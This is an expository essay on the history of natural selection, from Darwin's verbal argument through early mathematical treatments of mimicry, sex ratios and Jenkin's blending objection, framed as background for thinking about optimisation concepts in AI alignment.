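# Natural selection before and after population genetics, and what its history suggests about defining optimisation in AI alignment

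## Natural selection, fitness and the difference between a verbal and a formal theory

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, two British naturalists, published the idea together in 1858, and Darwin gave the full argument in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). He used natural selection to explain how one species could give rise to others, and how organs as intricate as the eye could come about without a designer.

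Darwin made his argument in words, with a little arithmetic about population growth, and he had no correct account of how parents pass traits to their offspring. In 1900 biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's breeding experiments on peas, which provided the basis for a correct account. Between 1918 and 1932 Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright combined Mendel's rules with Darwin's theory in equations, and so founded population genetics, the mathematical study of how the genetic make-up of populations changes. Provine's history of the field (2001) uses 1918 to divide their work from earlier mathematics of heredity. In 1959 the zoologist Ernst Mayr questioned how much this mathematical work had contributed and attacked what he called "beanbag genetics", the habit of treating genes as independent units, like coloured beans in a bag. Haldane answered him in 1964 in *A Defense of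 Beanbag Genetics*.

This history bears on how useful a concept can be before anyone formalises it, and on what formalising it changes. It is a good case to study because scientists used Darwin's theory for decades in both verbal and formal versions, and because biologists and philosophers still dispute the definition of fitness, its central term. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, now cite this history in arguments about their own informal concepts.

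### Three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, and many later summaries follow his. In the wording he came to prefer, with one addition, they are:

1. **Variation.** Members of a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. **Inheritance.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members of the population.
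3. **Differential reproduction.** Individuals with some variants leave more offspring than individuals with others, and they do so because of those variants.

When a population meets all three conditions, the variants that leave more offspring generally become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which some wolves have longer legs than others. The long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and are less likely to starve before they breed. Their cubs tend to have long legs too, so the next generation contains a larger share of long-legged wolves, and the cycle repeats.

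The added phrase is "because of those variants". Lewontin required only that different variants leave different numbers of offspring, and *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter in the philosophy of biology, points out that this wording also covers accidents. If a rockfall kills mostly short-legged wolves, long legs become more common even though they gave no protection against falling rocks. Most biologists call this genetic drift, meaning random change in the make-up of a population, and reserve "selection" for cases where the trait itself affects reproduction.

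Lewontin stressed how general the conditions are. They do not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so a population could evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through teaching. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one strain divides faster than the other. Selection involves no foresight and has no built-in tendency towards progress. Wolves with longer legs spread because they leave more offspring now, whatever the consequences for wolves a thousand generations later.

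These conditions do not quite guarantee change, however. *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes a population of four asexual organisms, two large and two small, in which the large ones reproduce more. If the large pair leave three offspring, one of them small, and the small pair leave one small offspring, the new generation again has two large and two small members. Size varied, offspring tended to resemble their parents, and size affected reproduction, but the population did not change because a bias in inheritance cancelled the reproductive advantage of the large organisms. To know when this happens, one has to specify how inheritance works and how large the advantage is.

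### Genes, alleles and their frequencies

In most organisms, the resemblance between parents and offspring comes largely from genes, which are stretches of DNA on the chromosomes in each cell. A *locus* is a place on a chromosome, and an *allele* is one of the variants of the gene that can occupy it. Animals and many plants carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, and so have two alleles at each locus. An organism with two copies of the same allele is a *homozygote* at that locus, and one with two different alleles is a *heterozygote*. An organism's *genotype* is the combination of alleles it carries.

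An allele is *dominant* if one copy has the same visible effect as two. Haldane (1924), in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, wrote of organisms with two, one or no "doses" of a factor. Under complete dominance, only organisms with no dose show the other character, which geneticists call *recessive*. A recessive character can therefore be hidden in one generation and reappear in the next. When two organisms with one dose each (heterozygotes) mate, both look dominant, but on average a quarter of their offspring show the recessive character.

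Population geneticists describe a population by its *allele frequencies*, each allele's share of all the copies of a gene. Biology LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* gives an example from threespine sticklebacks, small fish whose armour depends partly on one gene. One allele, C, is associated with complete plating and another, L, with low plating. Biologists released young fish of mixed ancestry into freshwater ponds and tracked their genotypes. Of every 100 juveniles, 55 were CC, 23 were LC and 22 were LL. Each LC fish had one copy of L and each LL fish had two, so L made up 67 of the 200 copies, a frequency of 33.5 per cent. Among the adults, 21 per cent were CC, 53 per cent were LC and 26 per cent were LL, which puts L at 52.5 per cent. Differences in survival had raised the frequency of L by 19 percentage points within a single lifetime.

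### The simplest equation of selection

The simplest mathematical treatment leaves out mating and dominance altogether. Imagine a large population of asexual organisms of two types, A and B. All of them reproduce at the same time and then die, and every offspring is an exact copy of its parent. No mutation occurs and no organism enters or leaves the population. Let p be the frequency of A, and let w_A and w_B be the fitnesses of the two types, meaning here the average number of offspring that an individual of each type leaves. The frequency of A in the next generation, p', is then

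p' = p·w_A / w̄, where w̄ = p·w_A + (1 − p)·w_B.

w̄ is the *mean fitness* of the population, the average number of offspring per individual across both types. The equation divides A's contribution to the next generation (the top line) by everyone's contribution (the bottom line), which gives A's share of that generation. If A's fitness is above the mean, A becomes more common.

Suppose A starts at 10 per cent of the population (p = 0.1), with w_A = 1.1 and w_B = 1.0. In a population of 1,000 there are 100 A's, which leave 110 offspring, and 900 B's, which leave 900. The new generation has 1,010 members, so w̄ = 1.01 and p' = 110/1,010, or about 0.109. In one generation, a ten per cent advantage has raised the share of A from 10 to about 10.9 per cent, a change that a naturalist in the field would hardly notice.

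To follow the population further it is easier to track the ratio of A's to B's. Each generation multiplies this ratio by w_A/w_B, so that after t generations

p_t / (1 − p_t) = [p_0 / (1 − p_0)] × (w_A / w_B)^t.

Here the starting ratio of A to B is 1 to 9. Over fifty generations it grows by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117, which gives roughly 13 A's for every B.

| Generation | Frequency of A |
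|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 22.4% |
| 25 | 54.6% |
| 50 | 92.9% |

A's share rises slowly at first, fastest when the two types are about equally common, and slowly again as B becomes rare. It gains about 2.4 percentage points per generation at its fastest, compared with 0.9 at the start and 0.6 at generation 50.

If the two fitnesses stay constant, the logarithm of the ratio should change by the same amount in every generation and plot as a straight line. Real organisms sometimes come close to this pattern. The University of British Columbia's *Models of Selection* describes a 1990 experiment in which Dykhuizen and Dean grew two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in competition and found such a line.

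Haldane analysed the same two-type case in 1924 with a much smaller advantage, in which 999 B's survive for every 1,000 A's. He found that A needs 9,184 generations to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population. That is about nine thousand years for a plant that breeds once a year, which is a short time in geology. With the ten per cent advantage of the worked example, the same change takes about 96 generations.

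All these results depend on the fitness values, which have to come from outside the calculation. Type A's fitness of 1.1 might come from a better metabolism, resistance to a disease or a colour that predators overlook, and the calculation would be the same in each case. The frequencies would also change in the same way if the population were collapsing, because they depend only on the ratio of the two fitnesses. With fitnesses of 0.55 and 0.5, the population falls by almost half in one generation, yet A still rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent.

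The sticklebacks show how biologists often obtain fitness values in practice. Heterozygotes made up 23 per cent of the juveniles and 53 per cent of the adults, and dividing the second figure by the first gives them a fitness about 2.3 times the mean. This number summarises what happened in the ponds, but a biologist would have to study predators, growth and armour to learn why the heterozygotes survived better.

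Fitness values can also change abruptly. Biology LibreTexts describes a macaque that was infected with an engineered relative of HIV and given an antiviral drug twelve weeks later. The amount of virus in its blood began to fall, which suggests that each virus particle of the original strain was now leaving fewer than one descendant on average. A resistant mutant, undetectable in week 13, had replaced the original strain by week 20. The equation accounts well for the speed of the takeover, given the two strains' fitnesses in the presence of the drug. Explaining why those fitnesses were so different requires knowledge of the drug and the viral protein it attacks, and the resistant type came from a mutation, which the simple model excludes. There is also an open dispute about what the fitness number measures.

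### Verbal and formal theories

Here, a *verbal* theory is one whose author states its claims and inferences in ordinary language, with at most some arithmetic. The claims of a *formal* theory are equations or theorems that follow from explicit assumptions. Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014), in *Not Just a Theory*, count Darwin's theory of natural selection as a verbal model, without meaning this as a criticism. A good verbal model makes clear which factors it includes and connects them to a conclusion by a chain of reasoning.

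Darwin's reasoning mostly gives the direction of change. Individuals with any advantage, he wrote, "would have the best chance of surviving and of procreating their kind". Matthen and Ariew (2002) describe the same inference, that advantageous heritable traits will spread faster than less advantageous ones, as central to common-sense thinking about selection. This inference doesn't determine how much faster they will spread, which Haldane considered a serious gap. His 1924 paper begins, "A satisfactory theory of natural selection must be quantitative." He argued that selection might be real and still be too slow to have produced the species we see. He therefore required anyone applying the theory to specify how organisms inherit the character in question, how they mate, how strong the selection is and whether it acts on both sexes or one. A writer working in prose can leave out all of these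 without noticing, but an equation connecting the strength of selection to the rate of change requires them.

Sometimes a factor that everyone has overlooked decides whether a verbal argument holds. Servedio and colleagues give an example from the study of altruism, behaviour that benefits others but reduces the altruist's own fitness. Biologists had long assumed that altruism would evolve more easily where animals stay near their birthplace, since their neighbours would then tend to be relatives who share their genes. When Taylor put this argument into a simple mathematical model, he found that animals who stay near home also compete with those relatives, and that in his model the harm from the competition exactly cancels the benefit of the help. Staying near home could favour altruism only with further assumptions, for example about the ages at which animals breed or the timing of dispersal.

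Verbal and formal theories differ in degree. *Evolution and Natural Selection* restates the two-type model without any symbols: if reproduction is asexual and exact, all the organisms live equally long and reproduce at the same time, none enter or leave, and those with some traits reproduce more than others, then the population will change. This statement is very nearly a theorem. Lewontin's conditions are looser, since "resemble" covers many patterns of inheritance, but they still have an if-then form. Darwin's own summary is instead a set of claims about actual species, some of which he phrased as rhetorical questions.

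The two-type equation gives exact answers for populations that fit its assumptions, but almost no real population does. Lewontin's conditions apply far more widely, including to sexual organisms and unreliable inheritance, but because they are so broad they have exceptions, such as the four large and small organisms. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, argues that every short summary of the theory must either simplify the biology to keep a firm prediction or cover every case with so many qualifications that it predicts little.

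A derivation can show only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Servedio and colleagues insist that observation and experiment must determine how often those assumptions hold in nature. Darwin could begin that empirical work without equations.

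## What Darwin's theory explained and predicted without mathematics, 1859–1900

### The argument of the *Origin*

Darwin called the *Origin* "one long argument", and it combines several kinds of inference. White, Hodge and Radick, in *Darwin's Argument by Analogy* (2021), find three stages in which Darwin argues first that natural selection exists, then that it can produce new species, and finally that it did produce the species now alive. This plan follows the astronomer John Herschel's rules for showing that something is a *vera causa*, or true cause. Gibson (2025) argues that the same rules led Darwin to rely on an analogy despite its complications.

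The case for the existence of natural selection starts from the observation that individual animals differ and that offspring inherit many of the differences. Breeders of pigeons, dogs and cattle knew this, and Darwin gathered evidence that wild species vary too. He then applied an argument he had read in 1838 in Thomas Malthus's essay on population, that a population multiplying by the same factor in every generation soon outgrows any food supply. Darwin calculated that a single pair of elephants, which he thought the slowest breeders, would have fifteen million living descendants after five hundred years. He corrected this in a later edition to nearly nineteen million after about 750 years. The error did not affect the argument, because no continent could feed either number for long. Most of the young must therefore die early or fail to breed.

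That conclusion follows deductively from the premises about breeding and food. The next step, from these early deaths to the spread of useful differences, is probabilistic. Darwin illustrated it with imaginary cases, such as the wolves, which can show only that the process is possible.

Darwin argued by analogy with breeding that natural selection could make new species. *Darwin's Argument by Analogy* sets out the comparison as a proportion: natural selection is to new wild varieties as breeders' selection is to new domestic varieties. As in arithmetic, one can swap the middle terms, so natural selection is to breeders' selection as wild varieties are to domestic ones. Darwin held that nature is by far the more powerful selector. If a more powerful cause has a greater effect, natural selection should produce new species where breeders produce only varieties.

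This last step is the weakest. Longer and stricter selection produces a greater change only if fresh variation keeps appearing, and Darwin could not show that it does. Thomas Huxley, his best-known defender, also complained that no breeder had yet turned one stock into two that could not interbreed. Burnett (2009), in *Savage selection*, questions whether the argument is an analogy and points to Darwin's remarks on selection by "savages". In the *Origin*, Darwin describes these people keeping their most useful animals alive through famines without intending to improve the breed. Their practice lies between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which makes the two look less like separate processes.

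Selection as described so far could change a species without splitting it. Darwin explained splitting by a principle of divergence, according to which the descendants that differ most from one another compete least, so more of them can live in the same area. He found twenty plant species, from eighteen genera and eight orders, in a three-by-four-foot piece of turf. The count agrees with the principle but is a weak test of it.

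The final stage of Darwin's argument is an inference to the best explanation. He asked why the animals of an oceanic island resemble those of the nearest mainland, and why a bat's wing contains the same bones as a human hand. Common descent explains both facts well, but it would explain them equally well whatever had caused species to change. Much of the best evidence in the book therefore gave little direct support to natural selection.

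### The orchid and the moth

In January 1862 Darwin received flowers of *Angraecum sesquipedale*, a white orchid from Madagascar. Each flower had a hollow spur eleven and a half inches long, with nectar only in the lowest inch and a half. In his book on orchids, published that year, he inferred that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue ten or eleven inches long, though no naturalist had reported one.

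He also explained how such lengths could have come about. When he pushed bristles and needles into the flower, the pollen stayed in place. It came away only when he forced in a thicker cylinder and pulled it out. A moth that could reach the nectar without pressing its head against the flower would therefore leave without pollen. Orchids with longer spurs would set more seed, moths with longer tongues would get more nectar, and each change would favour the other.

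Wallace supported the prediction in 1867. He had measured an African hawkmoth with a tongue seven and a half inches long, and he urged naturalists to look for the Madagascan moth as confidently as astronomers had looked for Neptune. In 1903 Walter Rothschild and Karl Jordan described a Madagascan form of the same hawkmoth, with a tongue more than twenty centimetres (eight inches) long, and named it *praedicta*. Later collectors found individuals whose tongues reached Darwin's eleven inches. Evidence that the moth feeds on the orchid came only in 1992, when Lutz Wasserthal photographed it doing so in Madagascar.

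The moth's discovery confirmed Darwin's claim about the spur's function but did not distinguish selection from design. The Duke of Argyll used the same orchid in 1867 as evidence of a creator's purpose, and anyone who believed that God had fitted flowers to insects would also have expected a moth. Darwin's account also implies that a longer spur benefits the orchid. Anders Nilsson tested this in 1988 by shortening the nectar tubes of Swedish orchids, and the altered flowers exchanged less pollen with their visitors. Wasserthal doubts that there was a race between flower and moth. He suggests that long tongues first helped moths keep clear of spiders hiding on flowers, and that the orchids then adapted to the moths. His explanation also relies on natural selection, but differs from Darwin's on which advantage came first.

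### Mimicry and Müller's calculation

Henry Walter Bates spent eleven years collecting insects in the Amazon, and in 1862 he published an explanation of why some butterflies there closely resemble species of other families. He argued that birds learn to avoid distasteful butterflies and then also avoid edible ones that look like them. In each generation birds eat more of the poor likenesses than of the good ones, so the resemblance improves. Biologists now call this *Batesian mimicry*, and they call the distasteful species the *model* and the edible one the *mimic*.

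Bates had geographical evidence. He told the Entomological Society in London that the colours of butterflies and moths from several families changed together every few hundred miles. Half a dozen species from different genera could look so alike that collectors had named them as one. In some places he had found the intermediate varieties still alive, and these suggested his explanation.

If Bates was right, a mimic should live alongside its model and usually be the rarer of the two, because birds would not learn to avoid a warning pattern that they often met on edible butterflies. Researchers still find this. *Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?*, a field study of three groups of look-alike butterflies, recorded 1,405 individuals of the model species and 61 mimics.

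Bates's explanation did not cover resemblances between distasteful species, since birds would reject both species without any copying. In 1879 Fritz Müller, a German naturalist living in Brazil, described two rare butterflies, *Ituna* and *Thyridia*, that look almost identical although both are distasteful. In *Ituna and Thyridia; a remarkable case of Mimicry in Butterflies*, he proposed that young birds learn by experience which butterflies taste bad, and kill some of each pattern while they learn. If two species share a pattern, those deaths are split between them, so each loses fewer.

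He then worked out how much each species gains. Suppose a region has 2,000 butterflies of one distasteful species and 10,000 of another, and birds must kill 1,200 butterflies with a given pattern each summer before they learn to avoid it. Each species loses 1,200 if the two look different, but if birds cannot tell them apart, the two species lose 1,200 in total, divided in proportion to their numbers.

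| | Rarer species | Commoner species |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the region | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Killed if the species look different | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Killed if they look the same | 200 | 1,000 |
| Saved by the resemblance | 1,000 | 200 |
| Saved, as a share of the species | 50% | 2% |

The commoner species gains 2 per cent and the rarer one 50 per cent, a ratio of 1 to 25. Müller gave the general rule in a footnote. Let a₁ and a₂ be the numbers of the two species and n the number killed while birds learn one pattern. The first species then saves n − n·a₁/(a₁ + a₂) butterflies, which simplifies to n·a₂/(a₁ + a₂). Dividing by a₁ gives the gain per butterfly:

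g₁ = n·a₂ / [a₁(a₁ + a₂)], and likewise g₂ = n·a₁ / [a₂(a₁ + a₂)], so that g₁ : g₂ = a₂² : a₁².

Müller could show in words that both species benefit. The algebra shows how unequally they benefit, and so which species natural selection should change more. A butterfly a thousand times rarer than its partner gains a million times as much, so a rare distasteful species could evolve into a nearly exact copy of a common one that hardly changes. If the two are about equally common, each should evolve to resemble the other, and eventually nobody could tell which had been the model.

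The calculation compares no resemblance with perfect resemblance, so it does not show that every small step between them would be advantageous. It also assumes that birds have to learn which prey are distasteful. Müller pointed out that the benefit would vanish if they inherited this knowledge. When Raphael Meldola read a translation to the Entomological Society in 1879, the naturalist John Jenner Weir objected that the birds in his aviary ignored distasteful caterpillars as they would pebbles, which he took as a sign of inherited knowledge. Bates was not convinced either. Mallet, in *Fritz Müller in 1891*, considers Müller's calculation the first mathematical treatment of any evolutionary question on Darwinian lines, and quotes Meldola's report to Darwin that nobody at the meeting had followed the "simple algebraic reasoning".

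### Difficulties that could have refuted the theory

Darwin named some observations that would refute his theory. If anyone proved that a structure in one species had formed "for the exclusive good of another species", he wrote, "it would annihilate my theory". To apply this test, a naturalist had to ask which individuals gained from a structure and how it helped them leave descendants. This gave naturalists a reason to record details such as where pollen sticks to a moth or how common a mimic is compared with the species it resembles. The weakness of the approach was that an ingenious naturalist could nearly always think of some benefit but had few ways to measure it.

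Darwin at first thought that worker ants and bees were "fatal to my whole theory". Workers differ from their parents in body and instinct, yet most leave no offspring, so they cannot pass on these traits. He answered that selection can act on families. A cattle breeder who likes the meat of a slaughtered animal breeds from its relatives, and similarly a queen whose sterile daughters work well will found more colonies. If the differences between workers had built up gradually, some nests should still contain intermediate forms. Darwin found them in West African driver ants, whose largest and smallest workers differ enormously but have a full range of sizes between them. He also used sterile workers as evidence against Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on the effects of habit, since these workers have no offspring to inherit their habits. Darwin did not establish how much the queen must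 gain for a trait that reduces workers' own reproduction to spread. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that this depends on how closely the queen and workers are related.

The peacock's tail posed a different problem because it seems to hinder survival. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argued that such traits evolve through *sexual selection*, or competition for mates. According to *Darwin Versus Wallace*, the theory held that males fight one another for females, which would explain antlers, and that females choose among males. *Explaining sex* quotes Darwin's claim that peahens had made the peacock splendid "by their continued preference of the most beautiful males".

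The evidence for female choice was thin. Darwin reported that when someone shot one of a pair of wild birds, a new mate often took its place almost at once. He inferred that many birds stay single because they cannot find a partner who pleases them. Fisher rejected this in *Sexual Reproduction and Sexual Selection*, a chapter of *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Later research on birds' territories suggested to him that single birds lack a place to nest and will accept any partner who has one.

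Darwin had also left open why females prefer ornaments. Fisher answered that preferences evolve too. If male birds with slightly longer tails survive slightly better, females that prefer them will have sons with that advantage, so the preference spreads. Long-tailed males then gain a second advantage because more females choose them, and tails keep lengthening even after the extra length begins to harm survival. Tail and preference grow together at a rate proportional to the growth already achieved, until the harm to males stops the process. Fisher argued for this exponential growth in prose, and Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick supplied mathematical models in the early 1980s.

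### The sex ratio from Darwin to Fisher

In most species with separate sexes, about as many males as females are born. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot attributed this to divine providence, citing 82 years of London christening records in which boys outnumbered girls every year. He argued that men die younger, so God provides extra boys to leave the sexes equal at marriage. Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, objects that Arbuthnot had no independent evidence of what God wanted. A believer could just as easily say that God wanted the strong excess of females found in many insects.

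Darwin offered a natural explanation for roughly equal sex ratios in 1871. Suppose a species produces more males than females, so that some males never find a mate. Parents that have fewer sons and more daughters than others will have more children that breed. Those children will inherit the tendency to produce daughters, so the excess of males will shrink. The same reasoning applies in reverse to an excess of females.

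Darwin's argument works only if animals pair off one to one. If each male takes three mates, females can make up three-quarters of the adults without any going unmated, so by Darwin's reasoning selection would not even out the numbers. Yet he knew of species in which males take several mates, and some of these have equal numbers of males and females.

Darwin withdrew the argument in the second edition of 1874, calling the problem "so intricate that it is safer to leave its solution for the future". He wrote that a tendency to produce one sex in excess would give no individual an advantage over others. Osborne (1996), in *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio*, found no explanation for the change in Darwin's published letters or in summaries of the others. Osborne suspects that Darwin was revising in a hurry and misread his own earlier reasoning, while Sober thinks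 polygamous species gave him good reason to retreat. Gardner (2023), in *The rarer-sex effect*, attributes the underlying difficulty to uncertainty about what to count. For most traits one can count a parent's offspring, but the sex ratio affects how many of them are male or female, and its benefit may not appear until one counts the grandchildren.

In publications of 1883 and 1884, Karl Düsing, a doctoral student at Jena, compared the number of grandchildren a mother could expect through sons and through daughters. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so all the males together have as many offspring as all the females together. If x females and nx males have z offspring between them, the average female has z/x offspring and the average male z/(nx), so a daughter produces on average n times as many grandchildren as a son. With 100 females, 300 males and 600 offspring, females average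 six each and males two. A mother of four daughters can therefore expect 24 grandchildren, and a mother of four sons only eight. When the sexes are equally common, every mix of sons and daughters gives the same expected number of grandchildren.

Düsing's algebra removed the need to assume one-to-one pairing, because the average number of young per male stays the same even if a few males father most of them. Sober therefore regards Düsing's argument as new, while Edwards (2000), in *Carl Düsing (1884) on The Regulation of the Sex-Ratio*, treats it as Darwin's argument in mathematical form. Düsing wrongly expected selection to equalise the sexes among adults. He also thought that parents adjust the sex of their young to whichever sex is currently scarce. Gardner notes that, taken literally, this would make the sex ratio swing back and forth between generations.

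The next corrections used little mathematics. In 1908 the Italian statistician Corrado Gini pointed out that deaths before breeding do not favour extra births of the sex that dies more. Survivors of that sex have more offspring each, but fewer of a mother's offspring of that sex survive, and the two effects cancel. Gini then rejected the whole principle because of a separate error. In 1914 John Cobb, a solicitor, restated the principle in terms of the resources parents devote to each sex, and Gardner credits him with something close to the modern theory.

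Fisher gave his version in 1930. He knew Cobb's paper, and he quoted Darwin's withdrawal but not the argument that Darwin had withdrawn. He reasoned that when parental care ends, the males of a generation have the same total *reproductive value* (expected contribution to future generations) as the females, because each sex supplies half of everyone's ancestry. If parents as a whole devote fewer resources to males than to females, those who produce extra males get more reproductive value for the same resources. Selection therefore raises the share of males until parents as a whole devote equal resources to the two sexes.

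Equal investment in sons and daughters need not produce equal numbers. If raising a daughter takes twice the resources of raising a son, the population should settle at two sons for every daughter. Deaths during childhood have a subtler effect. Suppose that raising a child takes 10 units of resources, that a child who dies young has used 5, and that one boy in five dies but no girls do. Parents then use an average of 9 units per boy born but 11.25 per boy raised, because the second figure includes the resources used on boys who died. Equal investment then means about 111 boys per 100 girls at birth, and about 89 per 100 at independence. Fisher thought that human births fit this pattern fairly closely. Sober puts the argument into symbols and concludes instead that extra deaths among young males leave males in the majority at independence. Despite the symbols, he seems to have used the average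 per boy born where the argument requires the average per boy raised.

Fisher's conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that animals mate at random in a large population. Hamilton identified this assumption in 1967 by considering parasitic wasps whose young mate with one another inside the host. If only one mother lays eggs in a host, she has the most grandchildren by producing just enough sons to fertilise her daughters, and many such insects do produce far more females than males.

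### The eclipse of Darwinism

By 1900 nearly all biologists accepted that living species descend from earlier ones, but many doubted that natural selection was the main cause. The biologist Julian Huxley later called this period the "eclipse of Darwinism", and the historian Peter Bowler used the phrase as the title of his 1983 book, *The Eclipse of Darwinism*. Neo-Lamarckians held that organisms pass on changes they acquire through use and effort. Supporters of orthogenesis believed that internal tendencies drive lineages in fixed directions. The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries argued that new species arise in single jumps. Some historians, including Mark Largent, think the word "eclipse" exaggerates Darwinism's decline.

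The doubters had serious reasons. St George Mivart asked in 1871 what use the slight beginnings of a complex organ could be. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was too young for slow change to have produced so many species, and by 1897 he favoured an estimate of 20 to 40 million years. Fleeming Jenkin, an engineer, argued that interbreeding would dilute away a rare advantageous variation. These objections concerned three quantities: how much advantage a small change gives, how many generations selection needs, and how much variation survives from one generation to the next. Darwin's supporters had no agreed way to calculate any of them.

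Direct evidence of selection was also scarce. After a winter storm in 1898, Hermon Bumpus took in 136 stunned house sparrows in Providence, Rhode Island, and compared the 72 that recovered with the 64 that died. He found that birds of extreme size or proportions had died more often. Bumpus had observed selection directly, but it favoured average birds and so did not show a species changing, which was the evidence Darwin needed.

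Vernon Kellogg, an entomologist at Stanford, reviewed the controversy in *Darwinism To-day* (1907). He distinguished the theory of descent, which he considered secure, from the theory of selection. He concluded that biologists had largely lost confidence in selection as a sufficient explanation of how species form, but that none of its rivals had won general acceptance.

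## The problem of heredity, from Jenkin's objection to Fisher's 1918 paper

Natural selection can build up small differences only if they last. Most naturalists of Darwin's time, Darwin included, thought offspring were roughly an average of their parents, a view biologists now call *blending inheritance*. If they were right, a useful difference would be weaker in the offspring each time an animal or plant that had it bred with an ordinary member of the species.

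### Jenkin's argument against rare variants

The engineer Fleeming Jenkin published an anonymous review of Darwin's book in June 1867, under the title *The Origin of Species*. He divided variation into two kinds. Common variation, such as slightly longer or shorter legs, occurs in every member of a species. A "sport" is a rare and marked departure, such as a child born with six fingers on each hand. Jenkin accepted that selection could use common variation to improve an organ that most of a species already uses, so that hares might become faster. He did not think this could turn hares into burrowing animals, because hardly any hares burrow and few would benefit from limbs better suited to it. He thought a new habit or organ would have to begin with a sport.

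He then used arithmetic to argue that a sport could not spread. Suppose a million animals are born and ten thousand survive to breed, so an ordinary animal has one chance in a hundred. A sport with twice that chance still dies young forty-nine times out of fifty. If it survives, it mates with an ordinary animal and has a hundred young, each with half its advantage. One or two of these survive and mate with ordinary animals, and their young have a quarter of the advantage. After a few generations the sport has two or three living descendants, whose advantage is too small to notice. Jenkin illustrated this with a white sailor shipwrecked among Black islanders, whom he assumed to be inferior. The sailor might become king and father many children, but Jenkin thought the islanders would never become white.

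A. S. Davis, in *The 'North British Review' and the Origin of species*, a letter to *Nature* of December 1871, corrected a mistake in this reasoning. Every animal has two parents, so if one animal in a hundred survives to breed, each pair must have two hundred young to keep the population steady. Jenkin allowed them a hundred. According to The Big Questions' *Jenkin Off* (2009), a blog post, his model therefore implies that all life dies out after a few generations. With two hundred young per pair, and descendants that always mate with ordinary animals, the calculation goes differently:

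| Generation | Surviving descendants of the sport | Advantage of each | Number × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 25% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 12.5% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 35.9 | 6.25% | 2.2 |

The last column levels off at about 2.4. Blending spreads the advantage thinly without destroying it, so the average animal ends up very slightly better. One sport makes no visible difference to ten thousand breeding animals, but a steady supply of similar sports would gradually change the species. According to The Big Questions, Davis's own version had the opposite fault, because it made the population grow without limit after a single improvement. A repaired version gives roughly the result Davis wanted, which favours Darwin. The post's author believed that Darwin never heard of Davis's correction, but Cambridge University Library catalogues a copy of Davis's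 letter among Darwin's papers.

Jenkin also asked what would happen if the descendants of a sport inherited its advantage undiluted. He conceded that they would soon replace the old species, though he called working out how soon "a stiff mathematical problem". Haldane solved problems of this kind in 1924. Jenkin dismissed undiluted inheritance because an animal would then have to display all the contradictory peculiarities of its ancestors at once, with a long nose from one grandparent and a short nose from another. He did not consider that an animal might carry a peculiarity without showing it.

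### How blending uses up variation

Blending also causes a more general difficulty because it reduces variation across the whole population. Fisher proved this in *The Nature of Inheritance*, the first chapter of his 1930 book. He measured variation by the *variance*, the average squared deviation from the mean. Suppose half of a population is 160 cm tall and half is 180 cm. The mean is 170 cm, everyone deviates from it by 10, and the variance is 100. If people mate at random and every child is the exact average of its parents, a quarter of the children are 160 cm tall, half are 170 cm and a quarter are 180 cm. The variance has fallen to 50.

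The same thing happens whatever the starting heights. Let x and y be the two parents' deviations from the mean, and V the variance of the population. The child's deviation is ½(x + y), so the variance among the children is

mean of ¼(x + y)² = ¼(V + V + 2 × mean of xy) = ½V,

because the mean of xy is zero when parents pair at random. After t generations the variance is V/2^t. After ten it is V/1,024, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the original.

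Variance is lost more slowly if similar individuals tend to mate with each other. With a correlation r between mates, each generation keeps a fraction ½(1 + r) of the previous generation's variance. Even if mates were as similar as parents and children usually are (r = 0.5), only about 6 per cent of the original variance would remain after ten generations.

Real populations do not become uniform, so anyone who believed in blending had to suppose that new differences supply half the heritable variance in every generation. Nearly every animal would then have to be a mutant in many characters, and selection would have to act on each new difference almost at once. Darwin saw part of this long before Jenkin wrote. Fisher quotes an 1842 essay in which Darwin called free crossing a "great agent in producing uniformity in any breed". Darwin therefore looked for a continual source of new variation,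 and thought he had found one in changes of food and living conditions, especially under domestication. But he noticed that wheat and cattle were still among the most variable species after thousands of years of domestication, although their food could not have kept improving all that time.

### Darwin's response and Weismann's objection

Morris (1994) reports that Darwin took about a year and a half to learn that Jenkin had written the review, and by then had decided it was the most valuable criticism of the *Origin* he had read. Darwin wrote in a letter, quoted in Pikaia's *Darwin e Jenkin una storia ancora in corso* (2026), that Jenkin had given him much trouble but had been of more real use to him than any other essay or review. In the fifth edition of the *Origin* (1869), he dropped the small role he had given to sports and relied entirely on slight differences among many individuals.

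Historians disagree about how much Darwin was giving up. Julian Huxley claimed in 1960 that Jenkin's criticism made Darwin rely more on the inheritance of acquired characters, and *A century of variance* (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018) credits Jenkin with showing that blending removes variation. Radick (2023), in *That Darwin's theory would have become more widely accepted immediately*, thinks that Jenkin did little harm to Darwin's theory. Breeders avoid swamping by mating their best animals with one another, and Darwin believed that the struggle for existence has a similar effect because it removes most of the inferior mates. In Radick's account, Jenkin became famous mainly because of Fisher's 1930 chapter, and the story that he had exposed a fatal flaw in Darwin's theory did not become common until the early 1950s.

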